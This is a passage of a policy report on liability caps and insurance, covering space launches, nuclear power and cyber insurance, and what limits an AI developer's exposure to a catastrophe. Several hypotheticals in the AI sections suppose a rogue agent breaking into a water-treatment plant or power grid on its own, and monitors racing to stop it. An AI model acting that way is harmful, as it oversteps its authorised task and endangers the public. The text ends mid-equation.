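Under a 1972 treaty, a country is liable for damage its launches cause on the ground abroad, even if it wasn't at fault. Britain's Space Industry Act 2018 requires operators to repay the government for such claims, and it allowed the regulator to limit the repayment. The Space Industry (Indemnities) Act 2025 requires every operator's licence to state a limit. The government already set limits in practice, so the change mainly gives investors certainty. For these claims, the British limit is more like a true liability cap than the American system is, because the operator's obligation doesn't resume at a higher level of loss.

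France is more generous to operators than the United States above the first layer. According to GAO, the French government covers third-party claims above €60 million without limit, and China and Russia also offer unlimited cover above a fixed sum. But government cover starts at a lower amount for some American companies than for French ones, since the lowest US insurance requirement GAO found was $23 million.

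American launch companies say they need government cover above their required insurance to compete with foreign companies, and told GAO that they would pass any extra cost on to customers. GAO could not tell whether this would drive customers abroad. It found that insurers were generally willing to cover up to $500 million per launch, about five times the average requirement, so private insurance could have replaced part of the government's cover. However, insurers warned that a single large loss could quickly change how much cover they offered and at what price.

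## Whether insurers make policyholders safer: nuclear power and cybersecurity

An insurer can make its customers safer if it can judge how careful each one is and has enough money at stake to act on what it finds. American nuclear insurers come close to meeting both conditions. They inspect the plants they cover and charge more for the riskier ones, although no study appears to have separated their effect on safety from the government regulator's. Cyber insurers have mostly relied on questionnaires whose answers they can't fully check, and there is little evidence that this has reduced their customers' losses.

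### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurance can make people more careful, although economists usually expect it to make them less careful. They also argue that insurers sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. An insurer has records of many accidents, so it may know better than its customer which precautions are worth their cost. Unlike a government agency, it also loses money if it misjudges a risk. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they add that competition helps, because an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs and win customers from its rivals.

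The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz took the opposite view in 2022, and Trout discusses their objections. One is that a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, reduces the amount of insurance, so it restores some of the caution that insurance took away but adds none beyond that. Another is that competition can discourage insurers from investing in safety. If an insurer pays engineers to make a factory safer, a rival can offer the factory a lower premium the next year without having paid for the work.

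Much of the dispute is about what to compare insured firms with. Suppose a firm would have 10 accidents a year without insurance, 14 with a policy that imposed no conditions, and 12 with a policy that required inspections. The inspections prevent two accidents, but the firm still has two more than it would uninsured. Trout counts insurance as reducing harm only if the insured firm has fewer than 10.

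Evidence from common accidents is mixed on whether insurers make policyholders safer. Trout cites research by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, who found that American drivers became 30% safer when they let an insurer monitor their driving. There is also some evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers based employers' premiums on past claims. But Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. A liability insurer can also reduce its costs without reducing harm, for example by coaching employers on how to avoid discrimination lawsuits rather than how to avoid discriminating. *The Dark Side of Insurance* adds that insurers need some threat of lawsuits to keep selling liability policies.

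### What each tool requires

Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* sorts the methods insurers use to influence their customers into seven categories, including pricing, loss prevention services and research. Each method works only under certain conditions.

| Tool | How it can reduce harm | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums based on risk | Careful customers pay less | A way to measure each customer's care |
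| Deductibles | Customers bear part of each loss | Customers who can afford their share |
| Conditions of cover | Customers must take a precaution to get a policy | Knowledge of what works and a way to check it |
| Inspections and advice | Experts find faults that the customer missed | Skilled staff and a policy large enough to pay for them |
| Safety research | Insurers test or develop safer equipment | Insurers that keep enough of the benefit |
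| Refusing claims | Customers who lied about their precautions lose their cover | Good records of what happened |
| Lobbying | The law requires everyone to take a precaution | Insurers that gain from fewer accidents |

Some of these tools work poorly against catastrophes. A customer with a $1 million deductible pays $1 million whether the loss is $2 million or $2 billion, so the deductible gives the customer no reason to make a disaster less severe. Refusing claims saves insurers money because they have to investigate only customers who file claims. For a rare disaster, though, the investigation comes too late to prevent it, and a refusal may leave victims unpaid.

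Insurers have an advantage when one customer's precautions also protect others. American car insurers have often given a 20% discount to drivers who install a tracking device that helps police recover stolen cars. The devices also deter thefts of other cars, which saves money for an insurer that covers many of them but not for the driver who installed the device.

### How American nuclear insurance works

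The Price-Anderson Act still caps liability for a nuclear accident, but the cap is much higher than the one the Supreme Court reviewed in 1978. Reactor operators now provide most of the money. The current amounts date from the start of 2024.

| Source of money | 1978 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $140 million | $500 million |
| Reactor operators | $315 million, or $5 million per reactor | About $15.8 billion, or up to $166 million per reactor |
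| Federal government | $105 million | Nothing |
| Liability cap | $560 million | About $16.3 billion |

The cap has grown more than fivefold after inflation. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap reflects how much insurance the industry can obtain and doesn't limit how much harm an accident can do. In many countries, the government covers losses above private insurers' limits (Tran, 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*). Congress instead phased out the government's share for large commercial reactors, which Trout attributes to concern that operators would rely on a public rescue.

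American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, has a monopoly on private cover. The Act channels liability to the operator, so ANI's policy pays even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Insurers can therefore put all the cover they are willing to offer into a single policy, instead of reserving some for separate supplier policies. But channelling also weakens the supplier's incentive to test its valves, much as the waivers between launch companies do.

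Operators fund their layer through retrospective premiums, which they pay only after an accident somewhere in the industry has used up the private insurance. Each operator owes the same amount per reactor, up to about $25 million per reactor a year. With 95 reactors, an accident that did $10 billion of harm would cost operators $100 million per reactor.

This arrangement gives operators a strong reason to care about one another's safety. Suppose an operator with one reactor could take a precaution that would reduce an accident's harm from $10 billion to $5 billion. The operator would save about $53 million per accident, and the owners of the other 94 reactors would save nearly $5 billion between them. ANI would save nothing, because it would pay its full $500 million either way. The main financial pressure to limit the severity of an accident therefore comes from other operators, not from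 the insurer or the operator's own bill.

Because no operator pays for harm above the cap, the Act provides an implied subsidy equal to the cost of insuring that harm. The Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 per reactor a year in 2008, while academic estimates have ranged from about $2 million to more than $20 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how likely an accident that exceeds the cap is. If such an accident would do an average of $50 billion of harm above the cap, the subsidy per reactor is worth $500,000 a year if the annual chance is 1 in 100,000, and $10 million if it is 1 in 5,000.

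### What nuclear insurers know about risk

ANI's nuclear engineers regularly inspect the plants it insures. It uses their findings to calculate an engineering rating for each site, which can add a surcharge to the premium. According to Trout, these ratings correlate with the government regulator's reports and the industry's own safety index. This suggests that ANI can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. But ANI may partly rely on the same records as the other inspectors, so the correlation doesn't show that it finds faults they miss.

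Insurers may also have judged the overall risk better than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 study by Chernick and colleagues, who calculated from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). A government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. A 1992 study of actual events, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that the insurers' figure was closer.

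The 1981 figure is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted down two years earlier, so insurers may already have raised their estimates. Premiums also have to cover expenses and profit, so the risk they imply is higher than the risk insurers expected. American power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. A risk of 1 in 400 per reactor-year would have meant about ten meltdowns. Either the plants became much safer after 1981 or the insurers' figure was too high.

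ANI has also been cautious about how much it will cover. Its $500 million limit is lower in real terms than the $60 million that insurers offered in 1957, which would be worth about $700 million today. Over the years, the pool has kept more of the risk itself instead of passing it to other insurers. Trout takes this as a sign of growing confidence, though ANI still doesn't offer larger policies.

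### Separating insurers from regulators

ANI's premiums are probably too small to change operators' behavior much on their own. Cover for a site with one reactor costs roughly $1 million a year, so even a 20% surcharge would add only about $200,000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to shut down, and a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its power for $40 a megawatt-hour would lose about $960,000 in revenue each day. This gives the commission's inspectors far more power over operators than the surcharge gives ANI's inspectors.

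Operators also inspect one another. After Three Mile Island, they recognised that one careless company could turn the public against the whole industry, so in 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, visit plants and rate them. INPO keeps the ratings private but shares them with the companies' chief executives, who can see how their plants compare with others.

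Operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants themselves and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Property insurance of this kind may improve safety more than liability insurance does, because an accident can ruin a plant without doing much harm outside it. The Three Mile Island accident led to about $71 million in liability claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion.

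American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after Three Mile Island, but it is hard to tell how much the insurers contributed. The regulator tightened its rules on training and emergency planning at about the time the operators created INPO and the mutual. All commercial plants came under the new rules and joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. Researchers could learn more by following plants after ANI raised their premiums and checking whether they fixed the faults before the regulator ordered them to.

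### What cyber insurers asked for and what they could check

Cyber insurance grew out of lawsuits over stolen data. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell residents when a breach exposed their personal information. Many of those people sued, and companies bought insurance to cover the cost. A decade later, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would work out which security measures worked and reward companies for using them.

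Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this mostly didn't happen. Schwarcz also criticised regulation by insurance with Abraham. Insurers typically ask applicants to complete a long questionnaire on matters such as whether they encrypt their data, update their software regularly and have a plan for responding to an attack. Some insurers also require particular measures, such as multi-factor authentication, where users give a second proof of identity as well as a password.

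A company can answer these questions truthfully and still be easy to attack. It may use multi-factor authentication but forget to turn it on for some old accounts, or encrypt its data badly. To find such mistakes, an insurer would need experts to test a large network and retest it as it changed. Brokers and customers press insurers to keep the process simple, and an insurer that insisted on thorough testing could lose business to one that didn't.

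Because insurers struggle to measure security, most base premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Suppose two hospitals have the same revenue, but one spends $500,000 more a year on security. If both pay the same premium, insurance gives neither a reason to spend the extra money. The state funds for fuel tanks had the same flaw.

Insurers also struggle to learn from the attacks they pay for. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers insurers supply after an attack sometimes don't want investigators to record which security measures were in place, because plaintiffs could use the information in court. Leaving it out can reduce the customer's liability, but deprives the insurer of data that could help prevent future attacks.

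### How far cyber losses fell

No study appears to have measured how much insurance reduced losses from cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe insurers' efforts as "largely ineffective" at reducing their customers' overall exposure. They base this on how insurers assess and price the risk, not on a comparison of attacks at insured and uninsured companies. Such a comparison would be difficult because companies that expect attacks may be more likely to buy insurance, and many victims don't report attacks.

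Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers more credit, linking their caution in the 2010s to the spread of multi-factor authentication. This is plausible, because an insurer can ask for the measure in one line of a questionnaire and many companies will adopt it. But companies may also have adopted it because of well-publicised attacks or pressure from their own customers, and the article provides no data to separate these causes.

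Trout cites the loss ratio of American cyber insurers, which is the share of premiums they pay out. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion, respectively, but the loss ratio was only 32.4%, lower than in previous years. It rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and later returned to its earlier level.

An insurer's loss ratio can improve without its customers becoming safer. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $50 million in claims. The next year, it doubles its premiums and claims rise to $60 million. Its loss ratio falls from 50% to 30%, even though its customers lost more. Exclusions and low insurance limits also improve the ratio without preventing an attack. Trout accepts that the results show only that insurers priced the risk well overall, not that they priced it accurately for each company.

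Trout attributes the bad years mainly to the pandemic, which moved many employees onto poorly protected home networks. Schwarcz and Wolff instead emphasise an unexpected surge in ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They date the surge to 2019 and 2020, so it began before the pandemic, and the pandemic can explain only part of it. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many premiums, which suggests that they had not anticipated how attackers would change their methods.

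### When insurance is likely to reduce harm

Trout first asks whether policyholders would take too little care without insurance. If they already bear the full cost of accidents and understand the risk, insurance can only weaken their incentives. Insurers have more room to improve safety when an accident would be rare, would cost more than the firm could pay and would mainly hurt people who aren't the firm's customers. A reactor meltdown fits this description well. Cyberattacks fit it less well because the company itself bears much of the cost of a typical attack.

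The next step is to ask whether insurers can act on that opportunity. The table applies Trout's main conditions to both industries.

| Condition that favours safer customers | Nuclear power | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| A few customers with large policies | Yes | Only at the top of the market |
| Clear, strict liability | Yes | Often not |
| Technology and threats that change slowly | Mostly | No, because attackers adapt |
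| A specialist insurer or a mutual | Yes | Seldom |
| Little competition between insurers | Yes | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Usually not |
| Harm that appears soon after the accident | Not always, since cancers can take decades to develop | Usually |

Trout favours clear, strict liability because it leaves less room for lawyers to reduce claims without reducing harm. A monopoly insurer has more reason to fund safety research because it doesn't have to share the benefits with rivals. Under a negligence rule, however, it might prefer to keep industry standards low, because courts often judge a firm by what its industry normally does. Mutuals have a more direct reason to invest in safety because their owners are also their customers.

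The two industries fit the theory but are a weak test of it. Trout developed the conditions partly from past cases that included nuclear and cyber insurance, so the match isn't surprising. The industries differ on nearly every condition, which makes it hard to tell which conditions matter. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would also benefit from wider use of insurance, though it didn't fund the paper.

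Fuel-tank insurance in Michigan suggests that insurers' ability to observe risk matters more than some of the other conditions. Leaks fell there even though private insurers competed for many small customers, because a tank's risk was easy to judge. A monopoly over cyber insurance would reduce the pressure to keep inspections light, but it wouldn't help the insurer learn which security measures work.

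### Rare events and large limits

Insurers usually learn about a risk by selling small policies and waiting for claims, but reactor meltdowns are too rare for that. If each of 95 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown in any year, the industry would average one about every 105 years. Insurers instead have to study how a meltdown could happen and look for warning signs at each plant. Cyber insurers have many more claims to learn from, but few of them involve an attack that disables thousands of companies at once.

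Insurers have more reason to do this work when the policy is large. Suppose a yearly inspection costs $100,000 and halves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would use up the whole policy. The inspection would save the insurer an average of $250,000 a year in claims on a $500 million policy, but only $2,500 on a $5 million one. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get much more attention than smaller ones.

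Even with a high policy limit, an inspection may not be worthwhile if the disaster is rare enough. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the inspection would save only $25,000 a year on the $500 million policy, less than it costs. Rules meant to keep insurers solvent only partly solve this problem. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, which gives them a reason to study serious disasters but less reason to study much rarer ones.

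Insurers also have to recognise a danger before they can inspect for it. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but business-interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers can price a risk they know about even when its probability is uncertain, but not one they have never considered.

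When insurers recognise a catastrophic risk, they often exclude it instead of trying to reduce it. Many cyber insurers exclude attacks by foreign governments and attacks on critical infrastructure. Japan's nuclear insurers excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, which the government covered instead. They therefore had no financial stake in whether the Fukushima nuclear plant's sea wall was high enough to stop the 2011 tsunami. Japanese law did not cap the operator's liability, but the operator still did not build a higher wall.

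## What limits an AI developer's exposure to a catastrophe

As of December 2026, no American statute appears to cap what an AI developer would owe for a catastrophe. A developer's exposure therefore depends on whether courts would find it liable and how much victims could collect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could pay for a disaster that caused $1 billion in harm. A $100 billion disaster might bankrupt it, and a $1 trillion one almost certainly would. Insurance would probably cover very little of the two larger losses. An Illinois bill supported by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would have freed developers from liability for some of the largest disasters, but the state Senate never voted on it.

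### How existing law would treat a catastrophe

Suppose an attacker uses a model to help take control of a water-treatment plant, and thousands of people fall ill. To win a negligence claim against the model's developer, the victims must show that it owed them a duty of care, that it took too little care, and that this caused their injuries. The developer could contest all three. Courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime, so a judge might find that the developer had no duty to protect strangers from the attacker. Even if it had that duty, there is no settled standard for how much testing is enough. The developer could also argue that the attacker would have gotten the same help from a rival's model, so better safeguards would have made no difference.

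The case would be different if the developer's own agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into the plant during a routine task. The developer would have no attacker to blame, but it could blame the business that chose the agent's task and gave it internet access. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, calls it "unsettled" whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share the responsibility.

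Doubt about whether a court would hold a developer liable, and for what share of the harm, lowers what the developer expects to pay. Suppose it thinks it has an even chance of losing in court and that a jury would assign it a fifth of the fault. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, it expects to pay a tenth of the harm, or $1 billion for a $10 billion disaster. Halving the harm would cut that expected payment by $500 million. If the developer were certain to be liable but its liability were capped at $1 billion, halving the harm would save it nothing, because the remaining $5 billion would still exceed the cap. Legal doubt therefore preserves some incentive to limit a disaster's severity, but unlike a cap, it also weakens the incentive to prevent small accidents.

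The European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which treats software as a product, no longer lets member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect. The previous directive allowed such caps if they were at least €70 million. The new one covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### The Illinois immunity bill

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) in February 2026. Cutinello, reporting on a hearing about the bill for The Daily Line, described it as an OpenAI initiative. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), this was a change of approach for the company, which had previously lobbied mostly against restrictive bills.

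The bill applies to "critical harm", which means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. If a hacker directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, ordinary liability would still apply.

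The protection covers only developers of frontier models, which the bill defines as models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. A developer would owe nothing for critical harm if it met these conditions:

- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it published a safety protocol describing its tests, its risk thresholds and its safeguards, and followed that protocol before releasing the model;
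- it published a report at the time of release, summarising its test results and what it did about any risks it found.

This is a conditional immunity that begins at $1 billion, not a cap on what a developer would have to pay. The table compares this immunity with a cap for a developer that was negligent but not reckless and met the bill's conditions. It assumes that all the harm is property damage and that the developer can pay.

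| Harm | Ordinary negligence | Cap of $1 billion | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | Owes $900 million | Owes $900 million | Owes $900 million |
| $1.2 billion | Owes $1.2 billion | Owes $1 billion | Owes nothing |
| $10 billion | Owes $10 billion | Owes $1 billion | Owes nothing |

SB 3444 would penalise a developer for limiting harm when the damage is near the threshold for immunity. Suppose a monitoring system could stop a runaway agent early enough to cut the damage from $1.2 billion to $900 million. Under a $1 billion liability cap, the system would save the developer $100 million per accident. Under SB 3444, it would cost the developer $900 million, because the smaller accident would no longer qualify for immunity. Developers are unlikely to act on this incentive openly, since one that deliberately let the damage grow would lose its protection. But the incentive could still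 make a developer less willing to pay for such a system.

Immunity can also encourage care, since a developer has a strong reason to meet its conditions. As with a negligence standard, the benefit depends on what the conditions require. SB 3444 would let each developer choose its own tests and thresholds, and the protocol would need only a high-level summary of them. To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to follow the protocol before release but not afterwards, when monitoring might catch a problem.

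A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by signing an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement would have to give the agency access to the developer's models for evaluation and let the government release information about models already available to the public. It would not have to require models to pass any test.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, an advocacy group, gave Illinois's SB 3444 a slim chance of passing. Of the people his group polled in Illinois, 90% opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to a WIRED report quoted in Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). The poll is weak evidence about SB 3444, because an exemption sounds broader than the bill's conditional immunity. Wisor was right about the outcome. The bill returned to the committee that assigns bills on 22 May, the last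 action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Developers must also write plans for reducing risk (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). These duties apply even if a developer could lose little in court.

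### Federal proposals and developers' positions

The Trump administration has said it prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that liability would work better. Trump has also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October 2026, the administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

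Unlike rules, liability doesn't require the government to know which precautions work, and it applies to dangers no regulator has thought of. But it is weakest against disasters that would cost more than a developer can pay, which is where regulation or compulsory insurance would help most.

Some members of Congress want to strengthen liability. In September, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models when people misuse them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If a developer's assets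 already limit how much it can pay, higher liability would not raise that limit, but it would make the developer more likely to have to pay.

A federal law could also limit liability without setting a dollar cap. Most American injury law is state law, which Congress can override. If a bill replaced state claims with federal safety duties and gave victims no right to sue over violations, any developer that had faced only those state claims would in effect be immune. A federal AI bill's effect on developers' exposure may therefore depend more on which state laws it overrides than on its provisions on damages.

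Anthropic has supported both liability and direct regulation. In 2024 it asked California legislators to narrow a bill's penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm and to focus on holding developers responsible for actual catastrophes. By November 2026 it was asking for mandatory checks on AI and had delayed training its next model, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Such measures would reduce the risk of a disaster even if the developer could never pay for the damage.

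Anthropic has also drawn criticism for a draft federal bill that it circulated to legislators and that Politico published in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Insurance and its exclusions

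On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so that it could sell shares to the public. In it, the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than any single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, could cover (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also wrote that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (reported in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

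EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that insurers might lack the expertise to cover AI. Companies have a legal reason to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning about capacity isn't a measurement of what insurers could pay. But it is consistent with the limits on nuclear coverage, where American insurers provide $500 million per site after almost seventy years of experience with reactors. Insurers without expertise in AI would struggle to reward careful developers with lower premiums, a problem many cyber insurers have had.

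Little is public about how much insurance AI developers hold. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was insured for up to $300 million against emerging AI risks, though one of the paper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than a third of a $1 billion loss and 0.3% of a $100 billion loss. Policies this small do little to weaken a rich developer's incentive to prevent catastrophes, because the developer would still bear most of the loss. They also give the insurer little reason to study the worst cases.

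Many ordinary business policies did not mention AI, so they might have covered some of the harm it caused. Insurers are now ruling this out. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) treats the retreat mainly as an obstacle to the use of AI and proposes four policies to strengthen the insurance market. Trout notes that start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's employer have begun offering dedicated AI cover or helping insurers to price it.

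Insurers are cautious partly because a single fault in a popular model could affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of AI cover to each of 10,000 businesses and expects 1% of them to claim the full amount in a normal year. It can plan for $100 million in claims. If a faulty update causes full losses at 30% of the businesses in the same week, the insurer owes $3 billion. Selling more policies would not protect it, because the new customers might use the same model.

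Exclusions in customers' insurance policies could also increase the developer's exposure. If a hospital's insurer won't pay for harm done by an AI agent and the hospital can't pay, injured patients have more reason to sue the developer. The developer's contract with the hospital can limit what it owes the hospital, but it doesn't bind the patients. Some contracts increase the developer's exposure. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given indemnities with no maximum.

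### Assets compared with possible losses

Without a statutory cap, Anthropic's maximum exposure depends on its assets. The company had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but its cash flow for the period was positive. The loss came mostly from an accounting rule that required the company to revalue some notes as its share price rose.

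A loss of $1 billion would be far below this ceiling. Anthropic has already agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. For accidents of this size, legal uncertainty limits its incentive to take care more than a shortage of money does.

Larger losses are harder to assess, because other creditors would compete with the victims. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. If it went bankrupt and broke those contracts, its suppliers could claim compensation. In an American bankruptcy, accident victims usually rank equally with suppliers and behind lenders who hold collateral.

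The table assumes that Anthropic is liable for all the harm, that only its cash has value after a bankruptcy, and that suppliers claim $200 billion for broken contracts. It leaves out legal fees and other debts. The market value of $965 billion comes from a funding round in May 2026, described in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

| Harm | Compared with cash | Compared with market value | What victims would collect |
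|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.8% | 0.1% | All of it, without a bankruptcy |
| $100 billion | 76% | 10% | $44 billion if the company went bankrupt |
| $1 trillion | 7.6 times as much | Slightly more | $109 billion |

The $100 billion case is the most uncertain. Anthropic could pay this amount from its cash but might then be unable to pay for the computing power it needs. If investors still believed in the company, it could sell new shares and pay everyone in full. If they didn't, the victims would collect less than half of what it owed them, even though its cash on the day of the accident was more than enough to cover the full amount. At $1 trillion, Anthropic could not pay in full even if the disaster didn't reduce its market value.

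### Why market value is a poor guide

A company's market value is what investors think its future profits are worth. Victims can't collect it directly, because shareholders risk only the money they have invested. Investors in the May funding round paid $65 billion for about 7% of Anthropic, and the $965 billion figure comes from applying the same price per share to the rest. A disaster would lower that price at once, because customers might leave, a government might order the company to withdraw its models, and key employees could leave, taking much of the company's value with them.

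BP could pay for the Deepwater Horizon blowout over several years because its other oil fields kept producing and the world kept buying oil. An AI developer that sells access to one family of models may have no separate business to pay for a disaster involving them. Google and Meta are more like BP, since their advertising businesses would probably keep earning money. But victims might not be able to collect from those profits if a separate subsidiary had developed the model, as the *Bestfoods* ruling showed for polluted sites.

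A developer's market value is a better guide than its cash to what its owners stand to lose. A precaution that removed a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster would be worth $100 million a year to society. It would be worth about $13 million a year to the owners if they counted only the $131 billion in cash that claimants could take, but nearly $97 million if they expected the disaster to destroy the whole company. A highly valued developer may therefore have almost the right incentive to prevent such a disaster, even though it could not fully compensate the victims.

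As with the loss of a nuclear reactor, the prospect of losing the company gives its owners a reason to prevent a disaster but not to limit its severity. If a $500 billion disaster would destroy the company, they gain nothing from a precaution that halves the harm but still leaves the company bankrupt.

A high market value also makes caution expensive. Anthropic has warned, according to EconoTimes, that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position. If a delay cost the company 1% of its value, its owners would lose almost $10 billion, and they would break even only if the delay lowered the chance of losing the company by at least about 1 percentage point. The cost to society could be much smaller, because some of the lost sales would go to a rival.

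Liability gives developers no incentive to prevent human extinction. Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to sue. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. Developers have other reasons to prevent extinction, including their own survival, but raising a liability cap or requiring more insurance would not give them another.

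### Small developers and open models

A small developer reaches the ceiling at a much smaller loss. A start-up with $50 million in assets could pay for only a twentieth of a $1 billion loss. It could cause far more harm than it can pay for without training a frontier model, for example by building an agent on a larger company's model and selling it to thousands of businesses. It is in much the same position as the small Texas drillers, and its most valuable assets may be software and the skills of its staff, which claimants can't easily turn into money.

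Large developers could also pass risky work to such firms, for example by licensing a model to a thinly funded company that deploys it in power stations. As with oil companies and their carriers, this would reduce the large developer's exposure only if courts did not hold it liable for the other firm's conduct.

Publishers of open models release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone can then run or modify a copy. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, suspend an account or withdraw the model, but a publisher of open weights can't do this for copies that other people run. The publisher therefore has to take nearly all of its precautions before release.

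Victims would also find it harder to make such a publisher pay. They might not know which model an attacker used, and someone else may have removed its safeguards before the attacker got it. If the publisher is in China and has no assets in the United States, an American judgment against it may be hard to collect. The new European directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A large company that publishes open models alongside a profitable business has more to lose than a university group or a volunteer project, even if their models could do the same harm.

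## How AI developers divide testing between common and rare failures

A developer that could pay for only part of the damage from a catastrophe has a financial reason to test mostly for common failures. The public record doesn't show whether developers do this. Much of the testing that Anthropic and OpenAI describe concerns rare disasters, and both companies have taken costly precautions that no court ordered. But their figures each cover a single project and use different units, so they can't be combined into a testing budget. Developers appear to be weakest at detecting and containing a model that misbehaves. A limit on what they would have to pay should discourage effort most in this area, though the weakness could also have other causes.

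### What a ceiling predicts

A chatbot's common failures include leaking personal data and giving bad medical advice, while a rare one might be helping someone start an epidemic. If developers respond to liability as the gas plant's owner did, they will probably spend most of their testing on harms that people often sue over.

In preparing for rare failures, developers will probably underspend most on work that makes a disaster less severe but no less likely, such as measuring how quickly monitors catch a rogue agent and practising how to cut off its access.

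### A budget of 100 tester-weeks

Suppose a developer has 100 tester-weeks a year to divide between common failures and one rare failure. Without testing, common failures would cost the developer $200 million a year. The rare failure would do $1 trillion of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the developer can lose at most $50 billion, its own expected cost from the rare failure is $50 million a year.

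Spending x weeks on a risk multiplies its expected loss by e^(−x/25). The first 25 weeks therefore remove about 63% of the loss, and the next 25 remove 63% of what is left. If y is the number of weeks spent on the rare failure and B is its expected cost in millions of dollars, the total expected loss is

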